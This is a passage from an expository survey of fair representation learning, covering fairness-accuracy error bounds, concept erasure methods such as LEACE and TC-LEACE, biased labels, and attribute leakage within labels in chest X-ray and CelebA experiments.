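These scores are far lower than those for FairSplit, although the data and attributes differ. In the mention task, where the program predicts whether a tweet mentions another user, the simple nearest-neighbor method recovered the sensitive attribute more accurately than the neural network did. The two groups are almost equally large, so its 57.3% accuracy still allows a parity gap of about 15 points. The main results may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Simai and colleagues report the run with the best trade-off out of five. In those results, gender could still be predicted from a LLaMA model's representations with about 63% accuracy.

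Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without a probe. They computed HSIC between the codes and the attribute, then shuffled the attribute labels 500 times to see how large HSIC would be by chance. At the 5% level they used, the test should find dependence in independent data about once in 20 runs. It found dependence in the original BERT representations every time. In the erased codes, it found none with samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 it found dependence in 13 of 20 runs on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. Some dependence on race therefore remained, but samples of 1,000 tweets were too small to detect it.

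## What does the separation cost when target and attribute are correlated?

Removing gender from the biographies also made profession harder to predict. Some loss is unavoidable when the target and the attribute are correlated, because some features, like makeup in the CelebA photographs, help to predict both. Keeping such a feature in the target subspace reveals the attribute, while moving it to the attribute subspace removes information about the target. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the resulting errors.

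### A floor under the errors

For groups A and B, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the base rates, $q_A$ and $q_B$ the rates of positive predictions, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the error rates. The proof takes three lines:

$$|p_A - q_A| \le e_A \quad \text{and} \quad |p_B - q_B| \le e_B$$

$$|p_A - p_B| \le |p_A - q_A| + |q_A - q_B| + |q_B - p_B|$$

$$e_A + e_B \ge |p_A - p_B| - |q_A - q_B|$$

The first line holds because a correct prediction adds equally to a group's base rate and to its rate of positive predictions, so only errors can make the two rates differ. The second line is the triangle inequality, and the first two lines together give the third. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap.

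The four lending rules from the first section, where 60% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, all respect this floor:

| Lending rule | Errors in A / B | Sum | Parity gap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0% / 0% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Forty loans to each group, repayers first | 20% / 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Imperfect predictor with equal error rates | 16% / 12% | 28 | 28 | 12 |
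| Lottery that picks 40% of everyone | 52% / 44% | 96 | 0 | 40 |

The second rule closes the parity gap as cheaply as any rule can, since its errors are exactly on the floor.

The formula can also give a floor that holds for any classifier that uses the representations. As noted earlier, no classifier's parity gap can exceed the total variation distance between the groups' representations, so that distance can replace the parity gap in the formula. This floor rises as the encoder makes the two groups' representations more alike.

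The sum of the two groups' error rates gives each group equal weight regardless of size, so the overall error rate can be low even when the rate in a minority group is high. Suppose group A has 900 applicants, 60% of whom would repay, and group B has 100, 20% of whom would repay. A lender who knows exactly who will repay approves 60% of each group. The lender makes no mistakes in A, but 40 of the 60 loans in B end in default. The error rate is 40% in B but only 4% overall.

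### Why the floor is not the price

A classifier that already makes many errors can often improve parity without making many more. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult income data with an adversary trained to predict gender, and varied the weight on the adversary's loss. The base-rate gap in their data is 19.7 percentage points. The table gives all figures in percent or percentage points.

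| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

A weight of 5 reduced the parity gap by 15.7 points and raised overall error by only 0.9. The network was probably unsure about many people near its cut-off, and changing a prediction that is barely better than chance adds little error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 more. Most of that 3.5-point increase came from the training method, since the floor hardly moved.

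The lower bound on error imposes no constraint when the parity gap exceeds the difference in base rates. On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target, ordinary training has a parity gap of 52.8 points, while the base rates differ by only 40. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that the bound is then negative, which allows both fairness and accuracy to improve. An adversarial method in their comparison lowered the gap to 45.9 points, with average precision of 84.9% against 84.5% for ordinary training. FairSplit's gap of 18.3 points is 21.7 points below the difference in base rates, so its error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points.

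### Changing only the base-rate gap

The floor matters most when a classifier is nearly perfect, because it has few errors to trade. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this case with smiling as the target and gender as the attribute, using features from the frozen CLIP image model. They resampled the four combinations of label and gender to vary only the base-rate gap, keeping the share of smiling people, the share of women, the sample size and all the training settings fixed.

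| Base-rate gap | Average precision, ordinary / FairSplit | Loss | Parity gap, ordinary / FairSplit | Floor for FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 / 96.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 / 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 97.5 / 96.4 | 1.1 | 14.4 / 6.6 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 97.6 / 95.3 | 2.3 | 24.7 / 12.6 | 12.4 |
| 35 | 97.8 / 93.9 | 3.9 | 35.4 / 17.4 | 17.6 |
| 45 | 98.0 / 91.3 | 6.7 | 45.7 / 20.3 | 24.7 |

As the base-rate gap rose from 5 to 45 points, the loss of average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points, and the parity gap FairSplit left rose from 0.7 to 20.3. A designer with strongly correlated data thus loses more precision and still gets less parity. Keeping the parity gap near zero throughout would have required a heavier penalty, which presumably would have reduced precision further. The 0.9 points lost at the smallest base-rate gap, where there was almost nothing to remove, look like a fixed loss from the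 method itself.

### Adding the shared directions back one at a time

The bound does not identify which features cause the loss. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) try to find these features in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*. They assume that the target and the sensitive attribute each depend on the features $X$ only through a few weighted sums. The weights for the target span one subspace, and the weights for the sensitive attribute span another. Directions that lie in both subspaces are shared, much like the third part of FD-VAE's code. The method starts with the target's directions at right angles to the sensitive subspace, then restores the shared directions in order.

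Let $Z_m$ be the representation with $m$ shared directions restored, and let $f(X)$ be the best prediction from all the features. The first main theorem splits the mean squared error of the best prediction from $Z_m$ into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid Z_m])^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid Z_m)\big] + \sigma^2$$

The last term is noise that no feature can predict. The term before it measures how much $f(X)$ still varies among people with the same $Z_m$. This term cannot rise as $m$ increases, because each representation contains everything in the previous one.

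The second theorem concerns dependence on the attribute. Shi and colleagues measure it by distance covariance, which is zero only under independence, and give a formula based on how far apart people's predictions are. Their formula is correct only when the two groups are equally large. Suppose nine-tenths of people have predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone in the remaining tenth has a prediction of 0.5. The published formula then gives a negative value for a squared quantity. If $p$ is group A's share of the population, the correct version is

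$$2p^2(1-p)^2\Big(2E|f_A - f_B| - E|f_A - f_A'| - E|f_B - f_B'|\Big)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_A'$ are the predictions for two random members of group A, and $f_B$ and $f_B'$ those for two random members of group B. Neither version implies that dependence grows with every restored direction, so a designer has to measure it at each step.

The algorithm does so:

1. Estimate a matrix $M_Y$ whose columns span the target's directions, and a matrix $M_S$ for the attribute's directions, from how the distribution of the features changes with each label.
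2. Multiply them as $M_Y \Sigma M_S$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The rank of the product gives the number of shared directions, and its leading generalized eigenvectors give the directions in order of importance.
3. Project the attribute's directions out of the features, and estimate the target's directions again from what remains.
4. Train one model on these directions alone, another with one shared direction restored, and so on up to all of them.
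5. Among the models that keep at least 95% of the original validation accuracy, choose the one with the smallest fairness gap.

This replaces a continuous penalty weight with a whole number, which is easier to search and to interpret.

### When dropping the shared directions gives independence

Shi and colleagues state that when no shared directions are restored, the best prediction is independent of the sensitive attribute. They assert this in their proof without deriving it, and orthogonality does not imply independence.

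Suppose income and neighborhood wealth are jointly normal with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Repayment depends only on income. Group A consists of everyone in the wealthier half of neighborhoods, and group B is everyone else. The directions for income and neighborhood wealth are perpendicular, so the method keeps income and drops neighborhood wealth. A lender who approves everyone with above-average income then approves 67% of group A and 33% of group B.

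The claim holds if we assume that the part of the features inside the sensitive subspace is statistically independent of the part orthogonal to it. The two parts are independent if the features are jointly normal and uncorrelated, with equal variances. Shi and colleagues drew their simulated features from such a distribution before shifting those of one group. In their experiments on real data, they standardized the features, which equalizes the variances but does not remove the correlations.

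Whitening the features first would fix the example but lose a quarter of income's variance. Income and neighborhood wealth would then correspond to directions 60 degrees apart, and projecting out the second would leave only the part of income that neighborhood wealth cannot predict, which is independent of the group. Shi and colleagues state that restoring all shared directions recovers everything useful for prediction, but by definition there are none to restore here, because the two directions still don't coincide. The algorithm could still restore income, because its matrix product is nonzero whenever the two sets of directions are correlated, so it would list income itself as shared.

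### The cost on Adult and Bank

Shi and colleagues tested their method on Adult, with gender as the attribute, and on records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns. The bank task is to predict whether a client will open a deposit, and the attribute is whether the client is over or under 25. Each cell lists ordinary logistic regression first and their method second. The parity gap here is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, and the worst-case gap is defined as before.

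| Dataset | Accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive gap | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.90 / 76.88 | 17.37 / 3.78 | 6.87 / 4.43 | 35.12 / 10.52 |
| Bank | 91.17 / 89.66 | 6.72 / 0.51 | 2.62 / 2.33 | 26.28 / 10.57 |

On Bank, the method lost 1.5 points of accuracy and nearly closed a parity gap that was already small. Adult is the harder test, and the eight-point loss there is more serious than it looks, because always predicting low income is right about 75% of the time and has no parity gap. The selected model's accuracy is also below the algorithm's 95% threshold, which would be 80.7%.

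Correlation between gender and income cannot explain most of that loss. Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network reached 83.4% accuracy on the same data with a parity gap of 3.2 points. The comparison is rough, because they measured the gap in decisions and used a larger model, but it shows that a much better trade-off is possible on Adult. Shi and colleagues compared their method only with competing methods, most of which scored below 75% on Adult. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) recommends estimating the best accuracy attainable at each level of fairness and measuring every method's distance from that limit. This would show how much of the loss comes from the correlation and how much from the method.

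### What if the labels are biased?

All these measures of lost accuracy count an error whenever a prediction disagrees with the recorded label. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes researchers on this trade-off for examining what accuracy means less closely than what fairness means. It cites redlining, in which lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants.

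Suppose the labels in the loan example come from past loan officers' judgments instead of actual repayments. In each group, 60 people would actually repay, but the officers marked 40 of the 60 in group B as bad risks. A lender who approves exactly the 120 people who would repay makes no real mistakes, yet has a 40% error rate in group B when measured against the officers' labels. The officers' errors account for the entire floor of 40 points.

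Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that there are always ideal distributions on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict, even if the same classifier shows a trade-off on the recorded data. But an ideal distribution is not necessarily the true one. If only 20 people in group B would actually repay, approving 60 people from that group produces 40 defaults.

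The reply therefore depends on facts about the labels, starting with the true base rates. Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to true labels as well as recorded ones, so parity stops forcing errors only if the two groups' true base rates are equal. If those rates were 60% and 50%, the groups' error rates on the true labels would still add up to at least 10 percentage points under parity.

It also matters whose labels are wrong. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. Within each group, the recorded chance of a positive label is then a linear function of the true chance. In the loan example, two-thirds of group B's repayers have the wrong label, so a true chance of 90% becomes 30% and one of 30% becomes 10%. The order of applicants within the group stays the same, so a lender who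 approves its top 60% picks the right people.

If the officers had instead marked down only repayers from one neighborhood, those people could rank below real defaulters from elsewhere, and enforcing parity would give loans to the wrong applicants. Favier and colleagues give the example of an American health program that used health costs to estimate health needs, although hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Equalizing the rates would not be enough, because the correction has to reach the patients who are sicker.

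### Which constraint recovers the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, work out when a fairness constraint leads training back to the classifier that is best on the true labels. They assume that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate $\eta$ in each, with errors spread evenly. A fraction $\nu$ of the disadvantaged group's positives, chosen at random, have negative labels in the training data. If the disadvantaged group makes up a share $r$ of the population, the main condition is

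$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big) > 0$$

When this condition holds, the classifier that best fits the biased labels under equal opportunity is also the best one for the true labels. Because the mislabeling is random, the group's recorded positives are a representative sample of its real positives, so the right classifier has the same true-positive rate on both. The condition ensures that approving nobody does not fit the biased labels even better. In the loan example, with equal groups and two-thirds of group B's repayers mislabeled, it holds as long as $\eta$ is below 25%.

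Equalized odds does not work here, because the right classifier approves the mislabeled repayers, who count as false positives in the records. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their argument applies only to missing records. If the 40 mislabeled repayers in group B were missing from the data, the right classifier would approve 60% of group A but only a third of group B (20 of 60), so it would violate parity.

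Wrong labels alone do not have this effect, because parity does not use labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) confirms that cut-offs chosen for parity on mislabeled data still satisfy it on the true data. It also finds that equal true-positive rates on the mislabeled data do not carry over to the true data when some unqualified members of a group are labeled positive, the reverse of the error Blum and Stangl study. A designer therefore has to know which way the labels are wrong before choosing equal opportunity.

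Missing records are common in practice. Favier and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration's fraud model relied heavily on tips from citizens. People may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same conduct, and the data would then lack many Dutch cases. Equalizing selection rates on such data would not necessarily recover the right model. As another remedy for biased labels, *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes keeping the recorded labels but reweighting the training examples so that training on them is equivalent to training on the unobserved, unbiased labels.

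### A test with two sets of labels

Researchers can rarely check any of this, because they seldom have both biased and reliable labels for the same people. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 students that has both. The biased labels are people's guesses about how each student would do at school, and the reliable ones are the students' actual results. The team trained models on the guesses with several fairness methods. As the models became fairer, they agreed less with the guesses and more with the actual results. The methods that scored best by the usual measure did worst on the actual results.

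This is direct evidence for the reply, though it comes from one small dataset whose training labels were opinions. Attractiveness in CelebA is also an opinion, so the argument may apply there, but it is weaker for Adult, where the label records what a person earned. Discrimination may be why a woman earned less than $50,000, but a program that predicts a higher income for her is still wrong about her income.

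## Can the attribute be hidden overall and still show among people with the same label?

Yes, and if the target and the attribute are correlated, a representation that hides the attribute across the whole population but still predicts the target must reveal the attribute among people who share a label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by a team from Wuhan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, proves this for both linear and perfect removal and measures the effect in photographs and chest X-rays.

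### What the label gives away

In the loan example, 60 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B would repay. Three-quarters of the repayers belong to group A, but only a third of the defaulters do. Anyone who learns whether an applicant will repay can therefore guess the group better than chance, without seeing the representation. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of a task in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024). People who want a service to compute an answer about them have to accept whatever that answer reveals.

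*Erasing the Wrong Thing* separates this from conditional leakage, which is what the representation adds about the attribute among people with the same label. Its measure is the AUC, here the probability that a random member of group A gets a higher score than a random member of group B, with ties counting half. Someone who knows only the label can reach

$$AUC = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{2}$$

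which is 0.70 in the loan example. The paper calls this the imputation ceiling. If the representation adds nothing to the label, no attack on it can exceed the ceiling, so an attack that does exceed it proves conditional leakage. An attack below the ceiling proves nothing, because it may rank people with different labels badly and people with the same label well. To measure conditional leakage directly, an auditor gives the attacker the true labels and counts only pairs of people who share one. A result of 0.5 then means that this attacker found nothing.

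### Why overall removal leaves the attribute within labels

Suppose that a linear score averages $g_1$ among repayers and $g_0$ among defaulters, in both groups alike. Its average then says nothing about the group once the label is known. Group A's overall average is $p_A g_1 + (1-p_A) g_0$, and group B's has the same form, so subtracting gives

$$E[\text{score} \mid A] - E[\text{score} \mid B] = (p_A - p_B)(g_1 - g_0)$$

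This is the parity gap formula from the first section, with average scores in place of true-positive and false-positive rates. LEACE enforces linear guardedness, which requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so the left side must be zero. If the base rates differ, $g_1$ must then equal $g_0$, and the score no longer separates repayers from defaulters on average. A linear score that does separate them must therefore have different group averages within at least one label.

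For example, if 60% of group A and 20% of group B repay their loans, a score that averages 0.7 among repayers and 0.2 among defaulters in both groups will average 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Subtracting 0.2 from every score in group A makes the group averages equal. But group A's repayers now average 0.5 while group B's still average 0.7, so a low score among repayers is evidence of membership in group A.

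The shift also makes predictions worse, because it brings group A's repayers closer to group B's defaulters. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every combination of group and label, and that the AUC for telling repayers from defaulters is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ within each group, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For repayers in A against defaulters in B, it falls to

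$$\Phi\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the base-rate gap $p_A - p_B$. With an AUC of 0.90 within groups and a gap of 40 points, this comes to 0.78. The AUC for repayers in B against defaulters in A rises to 0.96, but the loan example has only a sixth as many such pairs. The AUC over all pairs falls from 0.90 to about 0.84.

More powerful removal methods face the same conflict. The argument still holds if we replace a score's average with the probability that the score falls in any chosen range. If the representation is fully independent of the group, and a score computed from it is independent of the group among people with the same label, then the score must also be independent of the label. Preserving the target signal doesn't resolve the conflict either. SPLINCE (originally SPLICE) keeps the representation's covariance with the target, so whenever base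 rates differ, it must leave some covariance with the attribute among people with the same label.

### How an innocent feature becomes a clue

The earlier income example shows how this happens. LEACE keeps only the coordinate for steady income. Half of each group has steady income, so that coordinate gives no information about group membership.

Among repayers, however, 65% of group A and 79% of group B have a steady income, so a repayer with a steady income is more likely to be in group B than one without. This is because, of the people without a steady income, 45% in group A repay but only 15% in group B do. Among defaulters, 21% of group A and 35% of group B have a steady income.

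Even when the attribute is unrelated to the target, a representation can hide it overall and reveal it completely among people with the same label. Suppose that half of each group repays, and the representation is the exclusive-or of group and repayment: 1 for defaulters in group A and repayers in group B, and 0 for everyone else. Each value is equally common in both groups, so the representation alone reveals nothing about the group. But if an observer knows that someone repaid, 1 means group B and 0 means group A. The theorem doesn't force this leak, since the base rates are equal, and this representation is useless for predicting repayment. Still, the example shows that independence overall doesn't imply independence within labels.

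### Removing the attribute within each label

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes a variant of LEACE called TC-LEACE, for task-conditional LEACE. It needs people with known labels and known attributes for the fitting, and then works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance between the representation and the attribute separately among people with $Y=1$ and among people with $Y=0$.
2. Whiten the data, using the covariance matrix of everyone together.
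3. Project out the directions of those two covariances, then undo the whitening.

This removes at most two directions, and no other linear map that meets the same condition changes the data less. Afterward, every linear score has the same average in both groups among people with the same label, at least in the data used for fitting. The method isn't designed to equalize the averages over everyone. In the income example, where group is coded as $S = \pm 1$ and income as $q = \pm 1$, it keeps only the combination $0.91q + 0.12S$. The table gives the average scores in groups A and B.

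| Method | Score | Repayers, A / B | Defaulters, A / B | Everyone, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | $q$ | 0.31 / 0.57 | −0.57 / −0.31 | 0 / 0 |
| TC-LEACE | $0.91q + 0.12S$ | 0.40 / 0.40 | −0.40 / −0.40 | 0.12 / −0.12 |

TC-LEACE puts back just enough of the attribute to cancel the clue that income gives. The groups still differ by 0.24, which is the base-rate gap (0.3) times the gap between labels (0.8), as the formula requires.

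In the same example, the TC-LEACE score has four possible values (1.03, 0.79, −0.79 and −1.03), one for each combination of group and income, so a nonlinear attacker can read the group from it without error. Someone who doesn't know the label can learn nothing about the group from the LEACE score. Both guarantees cover only averages, so a designer who relies on TC-LEACE for secrecy could end up worse off than with LEACE.

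Once fitted, TC-LEACE applies the same map to everyone, so it does not need new people's labels. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* also removes the attribute within labels, but it uses a separate projection for each label and predicts the label to choose which one to apply. In an older approach, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) trains the encoder itself, using one adversary for each label that is trained to predict the attribute only among people with that label.

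### Demographic parity or equalized odds

Making the representation independent of the sensitive attribute overall guarantees demographic parity, as shown in the first section. By the same argument, making it independent of the attribute within each label guarantees equalized odds.

TC-LEACE achieves only the part of equalized odds that concerns averages. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) uses the established name for this condition, balance for the positive and negative class, which comes from the proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). Balance does not guarantee equal error rates, just as equal average scores overall do not guarantee equal selection rates.

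Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared the two kinds of removal on fairness data. They first deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer, to widen the base-rate gap. They then trained an invertible network to align the groups' representations, either overall or within labels. Each table cell lists results for ordinary training, overall removal and removal within labels, in that order. The probe columns give the best AUC for recovering the attribute.

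| Dataset | Probe, everyone | Probe, same label | Equalized-odds gap | AUC for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.85 / 0.55 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
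| X-rays, edema | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |

The Dutch data follow the theorem closely. Overall removal hid the attribute from probes almost completely, but left it as visible as before among people with the same label and made the equalized-odds gap six times as large. But on COMPAS and the X-rays, overall removal reduced the gap, probably because ordinary training had encoded much more about the attribute than the target required. Removal within labels did better on all four datasets. It failed on a fifth dataset, which describes crime in American communities, where the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. One group there had fewer than 80 records for a label, too few for a reliable alignment.

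Parikh and colleagues also describe a drawback that more data would not fix. Suppose that sick patients in one group usually have a more severe form of the disease than sick patients in the other. Making the representation independent of group among sick patients would then give the same representation to patients whose severity differs. A doctor could no longer read severity from it in the same way for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same problem in terms of risk and call it infra-marginality.

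### Chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays

The main experiment in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* concerns privacy. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can train programs to detect pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube to drain the air. The hospital is willing to reveal the diagnosis but not whether the patient has a tube, which is part of the treatment history.

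The 19,237 images come from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the base-rate gap is 77 points and the imputation ceiling is 0.886. The representations come from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The team fitted the erasers, trained the attackers and tested them on different patients. Unless a row says otherwise, each attack result in the table comes from a neural network or a logistic regression, whichever did better on validation data.

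| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Finding pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

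The LEACE version would have passed two common audits, although an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 among patients who shared it. In the first audit, a linear probe trained and tested on the images used for fitting scored exactly 0.5, as it must. In the second, an attack on the representation alone scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, which could suggest that the representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis. But only about a fifth of the pairs of one patient with a tube and one without have the same diagnosis, so the overall score depends little on how well an attacker ranks them. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* relies on a similar comparison. Its attacker identified gender with 54.8% accuracy on CelebA, against 58.0% for guessing from the label alone, which leaves open how much its codes reveal about gender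 among images with the same label.

LEACE and TC-LEACE leaked about equally within diagnoses, but LEACE lowered the AUC of linear classifiers by 0.176, compared with 0.042 for TC-LEACE. Nearly three-quarters of LEACE's loss came from comparisons between patients with tubes and patients without. Before removal, the linear classifier distinguished treated pneumothorax from images with neither pneumothorax nor tube with an AUC of 0.949. After LEACE this fell to 0.614, because equalizing the averages had lowered the scores of patients with tubes, an error in the direction the theorem gives. After TC-LEACE it was 0.887. TC-LEACE also did better on untreated pneumothorax, at 0.854 against 0.808, so its advantage does not come only from letting the classifier use tubes.

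The neural network lost only 0.021 after LEACE and 0.015 after TC-LEACE. LEACE hid the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it, and a hospital whose partners use neural networks would gain little by switching methods.

To see how much of the leak the theorem explains, the team also fitted the erasers on the released images, which avoids errors from applying them to new patients. After LEACE, a logistic regression given the diagnosis reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The unavoidable linear leak is therefore small. Nonlinear information accounts for most of the rest, since a neural network reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE in the same test.

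All the figures within diagnoses are somewhat uncertain because each of the five test sets has only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, and pairs that include one of these images make up about half of the comparisons. With two other image models, TC-LEACE leaked slightly more than LEACE within diagnoses, by 0.023 and 0.025.

### A correction that writes the attribute in

Another method made the leak worse. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) uses a regression to predict each representation from the protected attributes, then subtracts the prediction. In the paper's chest X-ray tests, the AUC of a linear model for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. On the tube data, however, a neural network's AUC among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803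 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text.

For one attribute with two values, the method in effect subtracts the average of each person's group from that person's representation. Suppose the representation is just the diagnosis, 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and that it averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among those without. After the subtraction, a patient with pneumothorax has the value 0.12 with a tube and 0.89 without. The representation now reveals which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, which it did not do before. The linear tests that Weber and colleagues used could not have detected this, because the subtraction makes the overall averages of the two groups equal.

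### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

With only one pair of labels from one hospital, the team could not tell how the effect depends on the strength of the correlation, so they tested representations from four general-purpose image models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. In each pair, one attribute was the target and the other was the sensitive attribute. The base-rate gaps ranged from zero to 68 points, and the largest was for smiling and high cheekbones.

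After LEACE, neural-network attackers given the target label still recovered the other attribute with average AUCs between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left more than 90% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5. This is mainly evidence that a linear method cannot stop a neural network, since most of the attribute pairs are only weakly correlated. The linear attacker's results are more relevant to the theorem. With CLIP's representations, its AUC among people with the same label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly correlated third.

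The benefit of TC-LEACE also depended on the correlation. In the third of the 85 pairs with the strongest correlation, it removed about two-thirds of the loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers in between-group comparisons. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the hypothesis the team had fixed in advance failed. Conditional leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE, by 0.004 to 0.009.

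A designer can at least estimate the loss beforehand. In these comparisons, the formula based on normal distributions, applied to the original representations, explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the loss LEACE caused. On the chest X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### From treatment history to race and sex

The proof doesn't depend on what the attribute means, so it applies to protected characteristics such as sex or race as well as to chest tubes, whenever the base rates differ. If a disease is more common in one sex, a hospital that removes sex from X-ray representations would suppress that real difference, and linear classifiers would make more errors in comparisons between women and men. The effect would probably be smaller, because few diseases differ between the sexes by anything close to 77 percentage points. The experiment on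 Adult, with a natural gap of about 20 points, may be closer to typical fairness problems.

The moral judgment is harder to apply to lending. The hospital agreed to reveal the diagnosis, so it has no reason to hide what the diagnosis implies about treatment, but a lender has made no such agreement about race. If past discrimination produced the difference in repayment, a method that preserves whatever the label implies also preserves the effects of that discrimination, and the first section's argument for demographic parity applies again.

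Tubes can also cause unfairness themselves. In one widely used collection of chest X-rays, 80% of the pneumothorax test images showed a tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found that a classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.94 when a tube was present and only 0.77 when it was not, although the untreated patients are the ones in danger. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) connected this to sex. In a second collection, 23% of men and 15% of women without pneumothorax had a tube. The classifier performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the test set so that tubes were equally common in both sexes. Removing sex from such a representation would probably leave the cause in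 place.

Kina and Petersen corrected for tubes without changing the representation. On X-rays where the usual pattern was reversed, so that only patients without pneumothorax had tubes, an ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. They recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without tubes, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, and the AUC rose to 0.73. On X-rays with the usual pattern, recalibration lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a tube, which a program can detect from the image. Correcting for sex or race this way would mean treating patients differently by group.

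## Does the separation hold for new tasks, new populations and imperfect labels?

A fair representation is most useful if it stays fair when other people use it. They may predict a different target or apply it to a population with different base rates. In the hardest case, nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute.

### Fairness without sensitive labels

Disentanglement seemed to offer a solution to that last problem. If a network gives each hidden factor behind an image its own coordinate, a classifier for one factor can ignore the coordinates of the others, including a sensitive one that nobody has labeled. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, tested this on 12,600 variational autoencoders trained without labels on seven collections of simple images. They treated each pair of factors in turn as target and sensitive attribute. They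 trained a classifier for the target on 10,000 labeled examples and measured how far the distribution of its predictions shifted with the sensitive attribute. All factors varied independently, so a perfect classifier would have had no parity gap.

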